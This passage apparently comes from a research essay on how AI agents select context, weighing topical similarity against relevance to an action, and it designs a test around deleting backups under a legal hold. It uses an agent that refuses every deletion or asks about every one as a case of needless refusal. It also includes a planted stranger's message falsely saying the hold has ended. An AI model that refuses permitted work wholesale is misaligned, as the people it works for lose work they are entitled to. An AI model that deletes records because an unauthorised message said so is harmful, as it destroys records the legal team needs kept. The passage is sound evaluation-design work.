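If wrongly deleting the snapshot scores −200 and keeping it scores 0, the email is worth +160 and the web page −160. Someone who selected texts by influence alone would keep both.

Experiments with robots show how much a memory can influence action without guiding it well. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) had a simulated robot return a block to the tray it came from. By then both trays were empty and everything else looked the same, so the robot could identify the right tray only from memory. The researchers swapped in memories of the two possible histories and compared the robot's movements.

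Changing the memory changed the robot's movement in all 64 pairs of histories. The robot chose the right tray 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had ignored its memory. But it chose correctly for both histories, on every repeat, in only 20 pairs. In a second task, the movements differed in all 24 pairs, yet the robot headed for the same tray whichever history it remembered. The researchers also gave two robot control programs memories from the wrong history partway through a task. All 48 runs of each program then went to the wrong target, so false memories influenced the programs at least as much as true ones.

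### What should count as the right action?

Zhang, Xiang and Chen knew which tray was right because they had written the task's rules before the robot moved. For an agent in a company, the right answer could come from outcomes, expert decisions or stated rules.

People ultimately care about outcomes, but judging an agent by them rewards luck. An agent that deletes snapshots without checking for holds will cause no harm 49 times out of 50. When it does cause harm, nobody may notice until a court asks for the records years later. Testing by outcomes works best in a simulation, where the tester knows which snapshots are under a hold and can run thousands of cases.

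Experts can decide cases that nobody wrote a rule for. A tester could give several storage administrators and lawyers the whole file and ask what the agent should do, before they see what it did. This is better than asking which texts are relevant, because experts asked about relevance may judge the texts by topic. But experts may disagree about actions as they do about relevance, and they can overlook the same email that the agent did. They may also rely on knowledge that isn't in the agent's store.

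Stated rules, such as "never delete a record under a legal hold", are easy to apply and anyone can inspect them. But they don't cover every case. This rule leaves open whether a backup copy counts as a record, and an agent can follow every written rule and still do something foolish. Whoever writes the rules also chooses the goals, so Dana's team and the legal team might write different rules.

A sensible test would use rules to decide the right action where they clearly apply and experts to decide it elsewhere, then check both against outcomes once those are known. The tester should fix the right action for each case before running any agent. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to call whatever a favourite system did reasonable.

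### A test set for relevance to the action

In ordinary test collections, texts on the right topic are usually also the ones that count as relevant, so a good score can't show whether a system is selecting for topic or relevance. A better test would vary the two separately.

| | Bears on the action | Doesn't bear on the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar to the request** | The current list of snapshots | A history of the company's backups |
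| **Not similar to the request** | The legal team's email | A lunch menu |

The tester should measure similarity with several embedding models, so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one. The texts should have similar lengths, dates and formats across cells. If all the decisive texts were emails and all the others were web pages, a system could score well just by selecting emails.

Each case also needs texts whose authors have no authority over the action. The web page is one such text, and it resembles the request. Another would be a stranger's message claiming that the Harlow hold has ended, which does not resemble the request. An agent fails if it deletes the snapshot because of that message, but not necessarily if it treats the message as relevant, since the message could be a reason to ask the legal team.

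Each test case should have two versions that differ in one fact, such as whether snapshot 12 contains Harlow's records or test data. The agent should keep the snapshot if it contains the records and delete it if it contains test data, so an agent that always refuses to delete will fail half the time.

The scores should reflect how serious each mistake is, which accuracy doesn't. Suppose an agent handles 100 snapshots, two of them under a hold. As before, a proper deletion gains 10, a wrongful one loses 200, and asking Dana a question loses 1.

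| What the agent does | Missed constraints | Needless refusals or questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes everything | 2 | 0 | 580 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 98 | 0 |
| Asks about everything | 0 | 98 | 880 |
| Finds both holds and deletes the rest | 0 | 0 | 980 |

Asking about everything scores well here only because the penalty for each question is small. If the penalty were 4 points, asking about everything would score no better than deleting everything, and Dana would probably stop reading the questions long before the hundredth. The tester should therefore report missed constraints and needless interruptions separately, along with the total.

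For every mistake, the tester should also record whether the decisive text was in the context, to distinguish failures to include that text from failures to use it.

### What would vindicate topical similarity?

A test set of this kind can show how similarity search fails, but not how often it fails in practice, because whoever writes the set decides how many of the decisive texts are dissimilar to the request. The same is true of the earlier tests of indirect questions and object-bound memories.

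Testing the standard fairly requires a second set, drawn at random from actions that agents or employees took. For each action, people would look for any text that should have changed it, including texts that no search had returned, as Blair and Maron did. This would be slow, but language models could now do much of the reading if people checked a sample of the texts the models rejected.

The tester would then run the same agent on these tasks with three kinds of context, each of the same maximum length: texts chosen by similarity, texts chosen for their bearing on the action, and the decisive texts that people had found. The tester should allow several queries for the similarity search, as many current agents do.

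Topical similarity would pass the test if its total result came within a small margin of the other two, including on tasks where a mistake loses many points. The tester should set the margin in advance. Finding no significant difference would not be enough, because a small test can miss a large difference. If 300 tasks turned up no missed constraints, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. If each missed constraint loses 200 points, that rate would mean an average loss of 2 points per task, a fifth of what a proper deletion gains.

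If the agent did badly even with the decisive texts in its context, the main problem would be that it fails to heed texts, not how they are selected. If it did well with those texts, but did no better with texts chosen for their bearing on the action than with texts chosen by similarity, then relevance to the action would be the right standard but nobody would yet know how to apply it. Developers would then have good reason to keep using similarity search, which is faster and cheaper, and to rely on other safeguards for deletions.
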